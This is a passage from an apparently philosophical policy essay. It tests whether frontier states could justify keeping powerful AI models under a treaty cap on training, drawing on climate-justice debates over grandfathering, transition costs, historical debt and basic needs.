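Knight's objection about pumping out carbon is weaker if the first movers did something more admirable than pollute. Kamminga (2020), in *The Intrinsic Justifiability of Grandfathering in Climate Politics*, accuses Knight of caricaturing Bovens, who wanted to respect investment and treated the emissions as a by-product. But Kamminga agrees with Bovens's critics that "first come, first served" is a poor rule for dividing a scarce resource. He avoids relying on the rule by arguing that the resource did not exist until the first movers created it.

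Kamminga calls this argument resources grandfathering. Arabia's oil was worth little until people in other countries invented drilling and the combustion engine. Likewise, the atmosphere's capacity to absorb carbon was of no use to anyone before industry. Kamminga quotes the economist Olivier Godard, who calls it a "retrospective illusion" to think that humanity already shared this resource in 1850. Kamminga argues that if Western societies created the resource, they didn't take it from anyone, and they may keep relatively high emissions as a starting point. In his view, China and India have no such claim because they industrialised later.

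He limits the claim in two ways. Western countries still have a duty not to harm others, and their high emissions have violated it, so they owe some compensation. Because they are rich, they should also help pay for the energy transition in the rest of the world.

The argument has a gap because the inventors of the steam engine created a use for the air's capacity to absorb emissions, not the capacity itself, just as the first person to make a fishing net deserves credit for the net but not for the fish. Kamminga also assigns the claim to whole cultures over centuries, which makes it difficult to say who inherits it. He lists Latvia alongside Qatar among the small rich countries that are not entitled to grandfathering.

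In a narrower and more useful example from Nozick, someone finds a substance, discovers that it treats a disease and takes the entire supply. He hasn't made anyone worse off, because without him nobody would have had the treatment. But the chance that somebody else would have found it grows over time, and Nozick suggests that this may limit the discoverer's right, for example by restricting what he can leave to his heirs. Nozick makes a similar point about patents, which take nothing from people who would never have had the invention otherwise, but do take something from a person who later invents the same thing independently.

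This supports a claim based on creation and gives a rough way to measure its strength. The claim is strong while others would still have lacked what was created, and it weakens as the date approaches when they would have created it themselves.

### Trying the argument on AI

None of these philosophers was writing about AI, so what follows is inferred from their arguments. The first inference favors the frontier states. A developer that trains a model makes something new by skilled and deliberate work rather than taking it from a common store, so neither Knight's complaint about carbon nor Torpman's about the cook applies. Some people would dispute the developer's right to the materials, but that objection concerns unjust origins. If the developer acquired the materials fairly, it has at least as good a claim to its model as the discoverer has to his cure.

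However, the claim belongs to the developer. The company xAI, not the United States government, trained Grok 4. If one person's rights do not extend to others, as Torpman holds, the government can say only that it is protecting its citizens' property, which it could also do by compensating them.

Kamminga would let a whole society inherit the claim, but his version would treat the two frontier states, the United States and China, differently. He denies grandfathering to China because it industrialised with technology that others invented. Chinese AI developers have likewise learned from American models and methods, although they have plainly also done work of their own. China would still find it awkward to defend a clause that exempted both countries because they invented the technology.

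The example of the astronaut on Mars suggests that the claim has limits. Working on a model might give its maker a right to that model, but it is hard to see how it could also give them permission to train the next one, let alone a veto over what other countries train. The draft by Scher and colleagues would nevertheless give the United States and China such a veto.

#### The thing that runs short

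States would adopt a limit because they thought further development was too dangerous, so the scarce resource is the amount of risk the world will tolerate, like the atmosphere's capacity to absorb carbon. AI developers didn't create any of this resource. They used some of it up as a by-product of their work, as factories did with the atmosphere, and Knight's objection in the carbon case applies fully to this by-product. Developers can take credit for building a good model, but they don't gain a right to expose other people to more risk by having done so in the past.

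Owning something does not give a person the right to use it dangerously. Torpman observes that a man who legitimately owns a knife still may not stab anyone with it. This holds even on the most permissive libertarian view, which places no condition on how much people may take. A frontier state could therefore have a good claim to its model's weights but no right to run the model if doing so would endanger others.

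#### A well that nobody else may dig

In Bovens's examples, people who miss out can still buy a farm, a boat licence or a permit. The treaties with a flat cap on training compute are stricter because they offer latecomers nothing similar to buy. A state with plenty of money and good engineers would still be barred from training a model like Grok 4. This is also worse than arriving late to a piece of land that someone else already occupies, because the treaty forbids the latecomer to build its own model even though doing so would leave everyone else's untouched.

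In a variation on Nozick's well, a village learns that digging another well might poison the groundwater, so everyone agrees not to dig. One family already has a well. The family's work produced it, but it is the only well because the neighbours agreed not to dig. If the family then charges a monopoly price, much of what it earns comes from the neighbours' restraint.

A frontier state under a cap would be in the family's position, since the halt would shield its models from competition. The developer earned what the model would have been worth in a competitive market. The rest of the model's value would come from the latecomers' promise not to compete, so the developer's labour can't justify keeping that part. This seems to be the most damaging objection to a permanent exemption, because it holds even if we accept that the developer made the model and that the cap is necessary.

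The frontier state might argue that it is a good steward, as the well owner could. Some libertarians hold that private owners look after scarce resources better than the public does, and one of them, David Schmidtz, thinks scarcity requires people to take resources out of the commons. Torpman replies that many forest owners cut down their forests for a quick profit and then move on. Ownership isn't evidence of care in AI either. The state would have to show that it had kept its weights secure and tested its models properly, and a rival that did the same would acquire the same claim.

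A frontier state could also share the benefits of its models. Hickey discusses a landowner who holds so much land that others have none, but employs them at a living wage. On his reading of Locke, this can be legitimate because Locke cared whether people could secure their own survival, not whether each of them had land. As long as some people remain insecure, anyone who uses more than he needs must use the surplus to support as many people as it would have supported if they had held it themselves. By the same reasoning, frontier states could keep their models if latecomers gained at least as much from them as they would have gained from models of their own.

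That would be expensive and might still be inadequate. Hickey emphasises that the support must be stable and safe from arbitrary power. A latecomer whose access depends on a foreign company's goodwill lacks that security, however cheap the service is.

#### When enough and as good ceased to be left

The Lockean argument protects only what people took before the commons ran short, so applying it requires a cutoff date. Frontier states would prefer the date the limit takes effect, since everything they had built by then would count as innocently acquired. But Bovens distinguishes when emissions became harmful from when anyone knew they were. Similarly, if models were already too dangerous before the limit took effect, the cutoff should be earlier.

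If the cap instead marks the level at which danger begins, the commons should have closed by March 2023 at the latest, because GPT-4, released that month, was already well above the cap in the draft treaties. Locke's argument would then protect none of the models above the cap. Drafters may answer that they set the cap low to leave a margin of safety. That would allow a later closing date, but they would have to say how large the margin is.

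A third possibility is that the commons has not run short, because the danger comes only from much more capable systems that nobody has built. In that case the existing models do not contribute to the danger, and a latecomer could train a model as large as Grok 4 and leave the world about as safe as before. There might be practical reasons to forbid this (inspectors may find a single low cap easier to check, for instance), but they would not depend on who used the commons first.

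Frontier states therefore have some difficulty justifying a rule that lets them keep models at the level of Grok 4 but bars others from building them. It is hard to see why anyone should keep such models if they are too dangerous to build, or why others may not build them if they are safe enough to keep.

The one good reply is to argue that the danger depends on how many states have such models. It might be tolerable for two states to have them but not twenty, just as a lake can hold some boats comfortably but not an unlimited number. The first owners would then have done nothing wrong, and it would still be right to stop the next ones. Bovens's argument fits AI best in this situation.

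The argument for restricting the number of owners works only for models that are well ahead of those with published weights. Models with published weights are only a few months behind the best closed ones, and it is too late to restrict who owns a capability once anyone can download it. A frontier state would have to make the case separately for each model that is far enough ahead.

### How much weight the claim has, and for how long

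Nozick's example of the discoverer suggests that how long a frontier state could claim exclusive possession of a model on the ground that it made it depends on when others would have caught up. Epoch AI's and ChinaTalk's highest figures for China's lag are both fourteen months, only about 6 percent of a twenty-year halt.

The fourteen-month figure is crude. Ahmed expects China's lag to grow, and many other states would have needed far longer to train such a model on their own, although they might have bought access to a Chinese one. Nozick also describes a probability that rises gradually, so the claim doesn't expire on a particular day. But the estimate would have to be very wrong for the true figure to be several decades.

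The claim has some weight. If drafters banned existing models overnight, the developers could fairly object that they had made something valuable under the rules of the time. That would support compensation, or a period of continued use to recover part of what they had spent. It would also support treating a finished model more leniently than a training run started after the danger was clear. Bovens reaches a similar conclusion about carbon, where early investments justify unequal shares at first but count for less with each generation. The claim should lose weight faster for AI, because it protects a lead of only months.

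Permanent exclusive possession needs a different justification. The most likely one is safety, since a world in which few states have powerful models may be less dangerous than one in which many do. But that would be a reason to limit the number of owners, and it doesn't settle who they should be. The right choice might be the states that built the models first, if they had proved especially careful, or it might be an international body that had never built one.

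## Testing the claim that giving up costs more than going without

A frontier state can argue that it should keep its AI models because losing something people rely on hurts them more than never getting it. Unlike the Lockean claim from first use, this argument doesn't depend on who built the models. Suppose a hospital has used a model to read its scans for several years and now employs fewer radiologists. If a treaty banned the model, patients would wait longer than they did before the hospital bought it. A hospital in a latecomer state that never had the model would see no change.

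Philosophers call the cost of adjusting to a new rule a transition cost. Knight's defence of moderate grandfathering rests on it.

### Two ways to count the cost of a cut

Knight imagines two equally well-off emitters, one emitting 6 tonnes and the other 3, who have to reduce their combined emissions from 9 tonnes to 6. Knight rejects the "marginal-cost argument" in defence of the heavy emitter, which is that each tonne she gives up hurts her more than it would hurt the light emitter.

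One problem is that the claim supports a more unequal split than even strong grandfathering does. Suppose a heavy emitter has been emitting 6 tonnes and a light emitter 3, and they must now share 6. Sharing in proportion to past emissions gives them 4 and 2, so they cut 2 tonnes and 1 tonne. But if each tonne cut harms the heavy emitter more, anyone who wants to keep the total harm low should shift cuts to the light emitter. The split might then be 5 and 1, which would raise the heavy emitter's share from two-thirds of the total to five-sixths.

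The premise is also probably false. People who emit a lot can usually still make some cheap and easy cuts that equally rich people with lower emissions have already made. A heavy emitter's first tonne of cuts is therefore likely to cost less than a lighter emitter's.

In his own version, the marginal-benefit argument, Knight supposes that nobody has any permits yet and asks who would gain more from each one. Suppose there are 5 tonnes to share and each emitter already has 2. Without the fifth tonne, the light emitter would fall from 3 tonnes to 2, a cut of a third, while the heavy emitter would fall from 6 to 2, a cut of two-thirds, which would probably hurt a lot more. The heavy emitter therefore gets the fifth tonne, ending up with 3 tonnes to the light emitter's 2.

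With 7 tonnes to share, the result is clearer. Once each has 3, the light emitter can go on exactly as before and has little use for another tonne, while the heavy emitter could use it to reduce her cut from a half to a third. The split is 4 and 3. (Knight doesn't rework the total of 6 in this way, but the same reasoning would put the heavy emitter's share somewhere between 3 and 4 tonnes.)

The heavy emitter produced 67 percent of past emissions, but she gets 60 percent of the 5 tonnes and 57 percent of the 7. Past use increases her share but does not fully determine it. She also makes most of the cuts, which fits the assumption that her savings come more easily.

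The argument relies heavily on percentages, and a large percentage cut isn't always painful. If two people are equally well off and one emits twice as much, the higher emitter may live somewhere cold with no buses, or she may be wasteful. In *Moderate Emissions Grandfathering*, Knight (2014) admits that the link between past emissions and transition costs is loose, but he thinks governments should assume it anyway because it holds often enough and they lack the information to do better. This justification is weaker for AI, because a treaty would mainly concern a few states and a limited number of critical uses, so inspectors could find out who depends on a model.

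### Needs, luxuries and habits

Critics object that grandfathering lets rich people keep luxuries while poor people lack necessities. Knight agrees that necessities come first, and he treats past emissions as only one consideration, which poverty can easily outweigh. Rich countries could cut their emissions to slightly above the world average, which would be consistent with his argument and still leave poor countries plenty of room to grow.

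Others object that extra permits reward people for luxuries they should never have taken up. Knight quotes the philosopher Garrett Cullity, who points out that continuing something may be defensible even if starting it was not, because stopping now can be a greater sacrifice than never starting would have been. Knight adds that the extra permits are hardly a reward, since they only bring the heavy emitter up to the same welfare as the light one. That reply will satisfy only people who think welfare is what matters.

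Knight's example assumes that the two emitters are equally well off, but real countries are not. He therefore adds a third person, who emits 1 tonne and is much worse off. If there are 9 tonnes to share and she needs 2, the other two still split the remaining 7 into 4 and 3, as before. He then considers a case in which she shares 3 tonnes with just one rich person. If she gets 2, the rich person gets 1, which is a cut of two-thirds for someone who used to emit 3 tonnes and five-sixths for someone who used to emit 6. The poor person's claim may prevail in both cases, but the heavy emitter has a better claim against her than the light emitter would.

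Another objection is that extra permits would keep rich economies locked into fossil fuels. Knight replies that a low-carbon economy is a goal, not a way of getting there, and that somebody has to bear the cuts in the meantime. This reply is convincing only if the extra allowance shrinks on a schedule, because an allowance that lasts as long as people depend on fossil fuels gives them a reason to stay dependent.

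People can also become dependent on purpose. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined a man, Louis, who deliberately cultivates an expensive taste, and argued that others shouldn't have to pay for it. Knight accepts this, but thinks most heavy emitters are unlike Louis because they grew up with their habits or need a car to get to work. A government that rushed to sign AI contracts during treaty negotiations would be much like Louis.

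### Why the argument matters most among rich states

Knight thinks almost any benefit that could go to either a rich or a poor country should go to the poor one. Past emissions therefore matter mainly when rich countries divide what remains among themselves.

Knight's best example is Australia and Germany, which were about equally rich in 2009, when Australia emitted 18.2 tons of carbon dioxide per head and Germany 9. A limit of 6 tons per head would require a cut of 67 percent from Australia but only 33 percent from Germany. Knight suggests limits of about 8 tons for Australia and 5 for Germany. Australia would still make the deeper cut, at 56 percent compared with Germany's 44 percent.

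Applied to AI, this argument would give frontier states less than they might hope. If states divided a world total of computing power for running models, the United States could ask for a somewhat larger share than an equally rich country that had hardly adopted AI. The argument would give very little support to a US claim to a larger share than a country whose clinics have no doctors.

### Time to recover from bad luck

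Another defence treats dependence on carbon as bad luck. Schuessler (2017) argues in *A Luck-Based Moral Defense of Grandfathering*, a chapter of *Climate Justice and Historical Emissions*, that people in industrial countries suffered a shock around 1990, when they learned that their way of life was dangerous. Their economies already depended on it, and in Schuessler's view they had done nothing wrong in becoming dependent.

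Schuessler thinks such people, even fairly rich ones, should get time to adapt but not compensation. He would let industrial countries cut emissions gradually, in proportion to what they emitted in a reference year such as 1990. In Kamminga's summary of the argument, the purpose is to buffer people against severe losses, and they should need the buffer less over time.

Proportional cuts have the drawback of leaving the ratio between countries' emissions unchanged. If countries that emitted 6 and 3 tonnes per head each cut by half, they emit 3 and 1.5. The gap in tonnes is smaller, but the heavy emitter still emits twice as much per head. Schuessler's buffer therefore needs an end date, or it will preserve the old proportions at a lower level.

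For AI, a lot depends on whether a limit would come as a shock. A hospital that bought a scan-reading service in 2024 could reasonably say it would. Anthropic could hardly say so now, since its head was publicly discussing a slowdown in September 2026.

### When people may rely on the old rules

In law and philosophy, someone has a legitimate expectation when she expects existing rules to continue and her expectation is reasonable enough that defeating it requires justification or compensation. Meyer and Sanklecha (2011), in *Individual Expectations and Climate Justice*, ask whether people in rich countries have a legitimate expectation that they can keep emitting as much as they do. They assume this level is unjust, and estimate that fair shares would require rich countries to cut emissions per head by 82 to 95 percent.

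An expectation first has to be a sensible prediction. If someone wakes up believing that Austria will give him 50 million euros, nobody owes him anything when the money doesn't arrive. Meyer and Sanklecha think a prediction that things will go on as before is sensible if it describes the present accurately and there is no good reason to expect radical change in the period it covers. They think the expectation about emissions passes this test because rich countries have long had stable laws and can probably deal with climate change without a revolution.

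The expectation must also be politically legitimate, which for Meyer and Sanklecha means that the laws of a legitimate state allow people to act on it. The state may later change those laws and then use force against people who go on as before.

Whether it is morally permissible to act on the expectation is a separate question. Meyer and Sanklecha think ignorance is no excuse after 1995 at the latest, when the UN's climate panel published its second report, and they see no reasonable disagreement about whether emissions have to fall a long way. But a person who cuts her emissions alone may give up a career or a distant university and make almost no difference to the climate. They think this can excuse her for keeping her way of life until a collective solution exists. It doesn't excuse waste, so if two light bulbs are equally bright, she should use the one that causes fewer emissions.

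All this gives her some claim to consideration, but not permission to continue. Meyer and Sanklecha think governments that act should choose the least disruptive scheme that still solves the problem. In *How legitimate expectations matter in climate justice* (2014), they add that defeating legitimate expectations causes significant harm, so governments can't treat the disruption as trivial.

Culp (2011), in *Comment on Lukas Meyer and Pranay Sanklecha*, objects that their political test only establishes what the law allows. He draws an analogy with private financing of political campaigns. People who ask whether this financing is legitimate already know it is legal, and they want to know whether a state that permits it can still justify its power. Likewise, if high emissions violate the basic rights of future people, as Meyer and Sanklecha believe, a state that permits them may be undermining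 its own legitimacy. Culp leaves open whether the violation is serious enough to have this effect.

His objection is especially strong in disputes between states. A frontier state writes its own AI laws, so it could refuse to regulate for years and then argue at a treaty conference that its companies had relied on having no rules. Those companies may have a claim on their own government, which encouraged them, but it is hard to see why a latecomer that had no say in those laws should bear the burden.

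#### How foreseeable regulation weakens the claim

*The Weight of Legitimate Expectations in a Just Climate Transition* (2025) argues that legitimate expectations create real duties, but that their justification may weaken over time and changed circumstances may override them.

Signals about AI regulation have been mixed so far. An American hospital administrator who heard Trump reject global regulation in November 2026 and then promise guardrails with China could still reasonably assume that her software would remain legal next year.

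A developer has less excuse for relying on things staying the same, because it follows the policy debate closely and usually expects AI to change the world radically within a few years. The claim is therefore strongest for users who had no part in developing AI, and weakest for the companies most likely to make it. The United States and China also can't use the excuse that acting alone achieves nothing, which may cover a hospital, because each could do a great deal alone.

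### A hospital that loses a model and one that never had it

We can compare the two hospitals from the start of this section using invented figures. Suppose the hospital in the frontier state used to have ten radiologists, who together read 100 scans a day. With the model, four radiologists can do the same work, and the other six have left. If the treaty bans the model, the remaining four can read only 40 scans a day, so the hospital falls 60 short. Hiring replacements takes two years, and the shortfall shrinks steadily to zero over that time.

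The latecomer's hospital has two radiologists, who read 20 scans a day. With the model they could read 50, so going without it means 30 fewer scans a day for their patients.

On the day of the ban, the frontier hospital loses twice as much. Over two years the losses are equal, because a shortfall that falls steadily from 60 to nothing averages 30. The frontier hospital then reads 100 scans a day again, while the other continues to go without its 30. By the end of a twenty-year halt, the latecomer's patients have missed ten times as many scans. (The frontier hospital also has to pay six more salaries, but that is the ordinary cost of not having the model, and has nothing to do with having come to rely on it.)

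Giving up is therefore worse than going without, but perhaps only for a couple of years. That period depends on the figures used, and if medical schools had stopped training radiologists, the shortfall might last a decade. The latecomer's patients also start out worse off, so on Knight's view each extra scan for them should count for more.

Knight's argument is also about dividing a fixed total, whereas a model can run in both hospitals. Transition costs are a reason to leave it running in the frontier hospital for a while, but not to keep it from the latecomer's hospital. Any reason to withhold it has to come from the danger of spreading the model or from a shortage of chips to run it.

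Transition costs also don't depend on where the user is. A hospital in Lagos that relies on an American model over the internet has the same claim as one in Boston. If a treaty let Americans keep using the model but cut off foreign customers, the frontier state couldn't defend the difference in treatment by citing the harm of sudden withdrawal.

How long either hospital may keep the model depends on how dangerous it is to run. Meyer and Sanklecha ask for the least disruptive scheme that works, so if running the model is an immediate threat, the hospital may get only a few weeks. Often a narrower exemption would be enough, such as letting the model keep reading scans in a monitored data centre after the public has lost access to it.

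### Why transition costs don't justify stronger models

Hospitals and companies don't yet depend on models that haven't been built. If a treaty blocks a better model that a company hoped to buy next year, the company misses an improvement but can keep working as it does today. The latecomer is in the same position, so a frontier state that calls the latecomer's loss tolerable has to say the same of the company's.

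Developers would lose money on unfinished training runs and half-built data centres. This might be a reason to compensate them, especially if they started before anyone expected a limit. *Who should get what when governments change the rules?* (Green 2019) names workers and corporations in the coal industry as typical losers from climate laws. Governments can treat those two groups differently, and they can also treat a hospital's patients differently from a developer's shareholders, because money can repay an investor but not a patient whose cancer nobody noticed in time. Neither the shareholders' loss nor the patients' is a reason to finish the training run.

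Maintenance is harder to classify. A hospital that keeps its model may need to make small changes to it after buying new scanners or when someone discovers a security flaw. The draft by Scher and colleagues permits small further training runs, which are probably plenty for repairs, but a series of repairs could add up to an upgrade. A drafter could prevent this by requiring applicants to name the fault each change would fix, and by requiring tests of whether the model had improved at anything else.

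### How to detect inflated claims

Knight mentions that governments have an incentive to overstate their costs of cutting emissions. A state that wants to keep its AI models would have the same incentive, and it would know much more about its own hospitals and companies than other negotiators would.

One useful check is to ask a state to estimate the cost of losing the model tomorrow, in two years and in ten. With two years' notice, the frontier hospital in the example could hire its six radiologists before the switch-off and never fall behind, so adjusting would cost little more than recruitment. If the estimate hardly changes with more notice, the state is mostly counting the benefit of having the model, which latecomers also go without.

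The estimate should also allow for substitutes. The loss is only the difference in value between the model given up and the best replacement the treaty still permits, and for routine work an older or smaller model may be nearly as good. Past interruptions can help measure this difference. If the hospital once got through a three-day outage by asking staff to work late, a prediction of disaster needs justification.

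When estimating the harm from withdrawal, negotiators should leave out any profits that the halt itself would create by shielding developers from competition, because that future income isn't something people already rely on.

A treaty could also discourage states from exaggerating their losses by charging them for what they claim. Suppose each exempted state had to pay latecomers 2 percent a year of the loss it said it would suffer from giving up its models. A state that claimed a loss of $50 billion would owe $1 billion a year, and one that claimed less would pay less but have to give up its models sooner if exemptions were cut back. The United States could afford to exaggerate anyway, so the charge would work better alongside inspections than in place of them.

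None of these checks would detect a state that made itself dependent on purpose. If dependence earns an exemption, a government has a strong incentive to put AI into as many hospitals and ministries as possible before the treaty takes effect, and the transition costs it reports will be real. Inspectors would need to check when each user signed its contract and whether it kept any way of working without the model. Systems that a government installed after negotiations began should count for much less, although patients who rely on them may still need time to move to something else.

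## Testing the objections from history, need and power

A frontier state has some reason to keep a model for a while if it built the model first or has come to depend on it. A latecomer state can accept this and still object to the exemption. It might argue that the frontier state got ahead unfairly, that its own people need the model more, or that nobody should have so much power over other countries.

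### How past use can count against a claim

Grandfathering gives the largest shares to the countries that have used the most. Neumayer proposes the reverse, with smaller future shares for countries that have emitted more than an equal amount per head. He calls the excess a Historical Emission Debt. For a given year, it is the amount of the country's emissions from that year still in the atmosphere, minus the amount that would still be there if that year's world total had been divided among countries by population. The country's full debt is the sum of these yearly figures.

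Suppose two countries have equal populations, and 100 tonnes of their past emissions remain in the air, 80 from one and 20 from the other. Equal shares would be 50 each, so the heavy emitter has a debt of 30 and the light emitter a credit of 30. If they have 10 tonnes a year to divide and spread the debt over 30 years, the heavy emitter gets 4 tonnes a year and the light emitter 6. (Neumayer also lets the debt shrink as old emissions decay, which this example ignores.) Dividing the 10 tonnes in proportion to past emissions would instead give them 8 and 2.

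Shue, in *Global environment and international inequality* (1999), starts from the rule parents everywhere teach their children, that they should clean up their own mess. He thinks that if a country has taken an unfair advantage by imposing costs on others without their consent, those others may demand that it carry extra burdens until it has lost that advantage. Much of his argument concerns who should pay, but it also bears on who may keep what, because a country that ought to lose an unfair advantage can hardly ask for a larger share on the basis of it.

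Defenders of the rich countries reply that early emitters didn't know about the danger. Neumayer accepts that few people knew about it before the mid-1980s, but he isn't blaming anyone. Someone who unknowingly eats another person's half of a cake has still had more than his share. Shue adds that people who cause damage innocently don't deserve punishment but are still responsible for it. Saying "I broke it, but I want you to clean it up" treats the other person as a servant.

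Others think ignorance matters more than this. Butt (2016), in *Historical Emissions*, quotes Caney's view that it would be "extremely harsh" to make people pay for something they could not have anticipated. Butt responds by asking what the emitters would have done if they had known. If we are convinced they would have carried on anyway, their ignorance made no practical difference, and their successors can't use it as an excuse. He doesn't require certainty but suggests something like the criminal standard of proof, beyond reasonable doubt.

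Another reply is that most of the early emitters are dead. Shue answers by comparing a baby born in Belgium in 1975 with one born in Bangladesh. Neither burned any coal in 1850, but the Belgian baby can expect better food, schooling and medical care because other people did. Gosseries (2004), in *Historical Emissions and free riding*, grants that the descendants of polluters aren't morally responsible for what their ancestors did, but argues that they may still be free-riding, since they enjoy the benefits while other people suffer the harm. In a later book he treated emissions before 1990 as morally unimportant for present duties. Duus-Otterstrom (2024), in *Climate Change, Historical Emissions, and Unjust Benefits*, objects that people who still benefit from those emissions may have special duties.

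Finally, poor countries also received some of the benefits, as medicines and better technology. Neumayer would reduce the debt slightly for this. Shue would not, because poor countries mostly had to pay for what they received, and many borrowed to do so.

### Whether the AI lead leaves a debt

None of these authors discusses AI, and some of their arguments apply to it better than others. Carbon dioxide stays in the air long after a factory closes, but a deleted model poses no further danger except through surviving copies and what its makers learned. If we applied Neumayer's formula to the danger that models create, most of a frontier state's debt would last only as long as its models did. Latecomers would then have a reason to demand that frontier states stop using dangerous models, but little reason to claim a larger allowance for themselves afterwards.

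Frontier states can't yet reply that the people responsible are dead. OpenAI trained GPT-4 only a few years ago, and the company still exists. If an exemption lasted for decades, Gosseries's argument would start to apply to the heirs, who would profit from a position they had not earned while other countries continued to limit their AI development.

The reply about shared benefits is stronger for AI than for carbon, because developers have given away many models. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) note in *Sovereign by necessity?* that American companies such as Meta pioneered this, but that Chinese companies now lead. But publishing one model doesn't give a state a reason to withhold another, and a latecomer may ask why the sharing should stop just when it is no longer allowed to build its own.

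#### Developers who warned of the danger

According to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* (2025), Dario Amodei warned in 2017 that an AI race between the United States and China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes". Four years later he co-founded Anthropic, which now builds some of the world's most capable models. We therefore know what Amodei did after warning of the risk, whereas Butt has to guess what carbon emitters would have done if they had known the risk of their emissions.

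He could reply that other people would have built the models anyway, and with less care. That may be a good defence, but it doesn't rest on ignorance, and we would have to judge it by what Anthropic has done. He could also say that he was warning about a future race and much stronger systems, and honestly believed that each model he released was safe. A developer who gave such warnings can't claim that the general danger came as a surprise, but can still claim to have misjudged when it would begin.

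One man's warning doesn't show what everybody else knew. A hospital that bought a scan-reading service can still plead ignorance, and so perhaps can developers who thought the fears were exaggerated. The American government can plead only partial ignorance. It began restricting chip exports in October 2022 because it thought advanced computing mattered to national security. It therefore knew that AI could be powerful, but that doesn't show it expected a catastrophe.

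### Where the lead came from

A frontier state will say that its lead came from hard work and investment, and much of it did. Woodward and Rogoyski put private investment in American AI at $285.9 billion in 2025 alone. But Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper about competition with China, credits the American lead in computing power to firms in Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands as well as the United States. Under a flat cap on training, all of these countries except the United States might count as latecomers. Their firms were paid, which weakens any claim to a share in the models, but it would be odd to deny the Netherlands models that nobody could have built without Dutch chipmaking machines.

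The same goes for data and labour. Language models learn from text and code that people in many countries wrote, and developers have hired workers in countries such as Kenya and the Philippines to label data. It is hard to say how much of a model's ability comes from either. Using a Kenyan newspaper to train a model doesn't take the newspaper away from Kenyans, and a latecomer could have collected the same text. Contributors therefore have a stronger claim to share in the model's benefits than to have it deleted.

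Export controls are a more serious problem for the frontier states' case, because the United States used them to hold a rival back. The Cairo Review describes how the United States went beyond refusing to sell its own goods and brought Japan and the Netherlands into the controls, though both were unwilling. Anthropic argues that without the controls China would have had everything it needed to match or overtake American AI, and that tighter controls could "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months.

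If that is right, a good part of the American lead over China comes from obstruction. This affects how long a claim based on creation should last, since its strength depends on how soon others would have caught up. China's measured lag includes months that the controls added, and the United States can't count those months in its own favor. (ChinaTalk's longer estimate of the lag corrects for what Chinese developers learn from American models, but not for the controls.)

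Anthropic has a commercial interest in saying that the controls work. The Cairo Review argues that they have done more harm than good, and cites DeepSeek's models as evidence that Chinese firms got around the controls. An American negotiator may take either side, but has to accept what it implies about the American lead. If the controls failed, the lead is mostly America's own work, but if they succeeded, the United States can't present all of it as a reward for effort.

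If the security grounds for the controls were good, China has no complaint under Shue's principle, because the advantage wasn't unfair. Accounts of the military risk differ. Anthropic says the Chinese military is already using DeepSeek's models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles, while the Cairo Review says China's leading AI developers are civilian companies with little or no connection to the military.

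The objection is also less useful to latecomers other than China. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped imports of computing power for most countries, but the Trump administration withdrew it in May, before its main obligations took effect. Export controls therefore do little to explain why Brazil or Kenya has no frontier model. China has the best complaint about them, but it would probably get an exemption too.

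### Whether changed circumstances can make an unfair lead fair

If the United States did gain part of its lead unfairly, it might reply that the world has changed since then. In *Settlement, Return, and the Supersession Thesis*, Waldron argues that a situation that was unjust when it arose may later match what justice requires, which he calls supersession. He developed the idea for land that European settlers took from indigenous peoples. *Supersession, Reparations, and Restitution* (Harrison 2021) notes that Waldron concentrated on Maori land in his native New Zealand.

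Suppose one village seizes half of its neighbour's pasture when both have plenty. A century later, a flood ruins all of the first village's original land. A fair division of the remaining pasture might now give each village half, which is what each already has. The seizure was wrong, but returning the land would leave the first village with no usable land.

A frontier state could similarly argue that powerful models have become too dangerous for more countries to own, so the present distribution is right however it arose. But in *Historic Injustice and the Possibility of Supersession*, Patton objects that Waldron has shown only that supersession is possible in certain limited circumstances, and he doubts that the colonisation of Australia meets those conditions. A frontier state would likewise have to show that justice now requires these particular owners, not just a small number of owners.

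The state also helped cause the change it is relying on, because AI developers in the frontier states built the systems that made further development dangerous. We would have much less sympathy for the first village if it had caused the flood by damming the river.

A frontier state that uses this argument to dismiss objections to how it got ahead will also find it harder to claim an entitlement for getting there first, because if present circumstances can override an unjust beginning, they can also override a just one.

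### Basic needs and luxuries

The objection from need doesn't depend on any of this history. In *Subsistence Emissions and Luxury Emissions* (1993), Shue introduced a distinction between subsistence emissions, which come from meeting basic needs such as cooking food or heating a home in winter, and luxury emissions, which go beyond an adequate minimum. According to a summary of one of his talks by PTRG (2017), a research group at the University of Edinburgh, Shue thinks it is morally unacceptable to ask the poor to give up subsistence emissions so that the affluent can keep luxury emissions.

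Emissions count as subsistence emissions when they come from meeting a vital need that could not reasonably be met with lower emissions. The emitter does not have to be poor, so a rich person's heating may qualify. Poverty is also not sufficient, since a poor person who burns coal despite having free solar power could meet the same need with lower emissions.

A strong enough need can override even honest ownership. Bovens cites David Hume's remark that a government may open the granaries during a famine and share out the grain. Bovens treats this objection as separate from a complaint about monopoly. Even when many well owners compete, a drought can put lives at risk by pushing the price of water beyond what villagers can afford. A single mine that produces all the diamonds is a monopoly, but nobody will die for lack of diamonds. A company with the only model that can make a convincing feature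 film would be like the owner of the diamond mine, so the objection from need would not apply to it.

Shue's later article adds that treaties should not require sacrifices from anyone who lacks essentials, even for a purpose they share. He imagines being asked, while starving, to stop searching for food and help repair somebody else's leaking roof. A poor state could make a similar objection if rich states asked it to give up life-saving AI to reduce a danger that their own developers had created.

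#### Which forbidden uses would meet basic needs

Subsistence uses that require frontier AI are hard to find. A model might read scans where there are no radiologists, warn of floods, identify crop diseases or teach children in a village without a teacher. These are basic needs, but a latecomer can probably meet most of them with models below the cap or with the stronger ones that developers have already published. The search for new medicines may require frontier AI, but a frontier state can share a medicine without sharing the model that found it.

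The best example is defence against hackers, because the model a country needs depends on the model its attackers have. Woodward and Rogoyski recall that in 2022 Costa Rica declared a national emergency after criminals locked its government's computers for ransom. Similar attacks have stopped health services elsewhere. If attackers get a frontier model, defenders with a weaker one may not find the flaws in their own software in time.

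The gap between open-weight and closed models can be large. In July 2026 British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model with published weights, on 41 recent flaws in a widely used piece of software. It never managed to run code of its choice on the target, the most serious kind of break-in. The best closed models, with their safeguards switched off, did so on about 20. The same skill is useful for repairs. Anthropic reports that its Mythos Preview model helped the makers of Firefox fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025.

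For now, though, most successful attacks exploit basic failings such as unpatched software. A poor state with a small budget would do better to fix those first. The claim that it needs a frontier model is mainly a prediction about the next few years.

#### Meeting the need through access

Frontier states can reply that latecomers don't need to own a model to benefit from it. Latecomers could use it over the internet, or ask the owner to check their hospitals' software. This would meet the need without creating more copies of the model.

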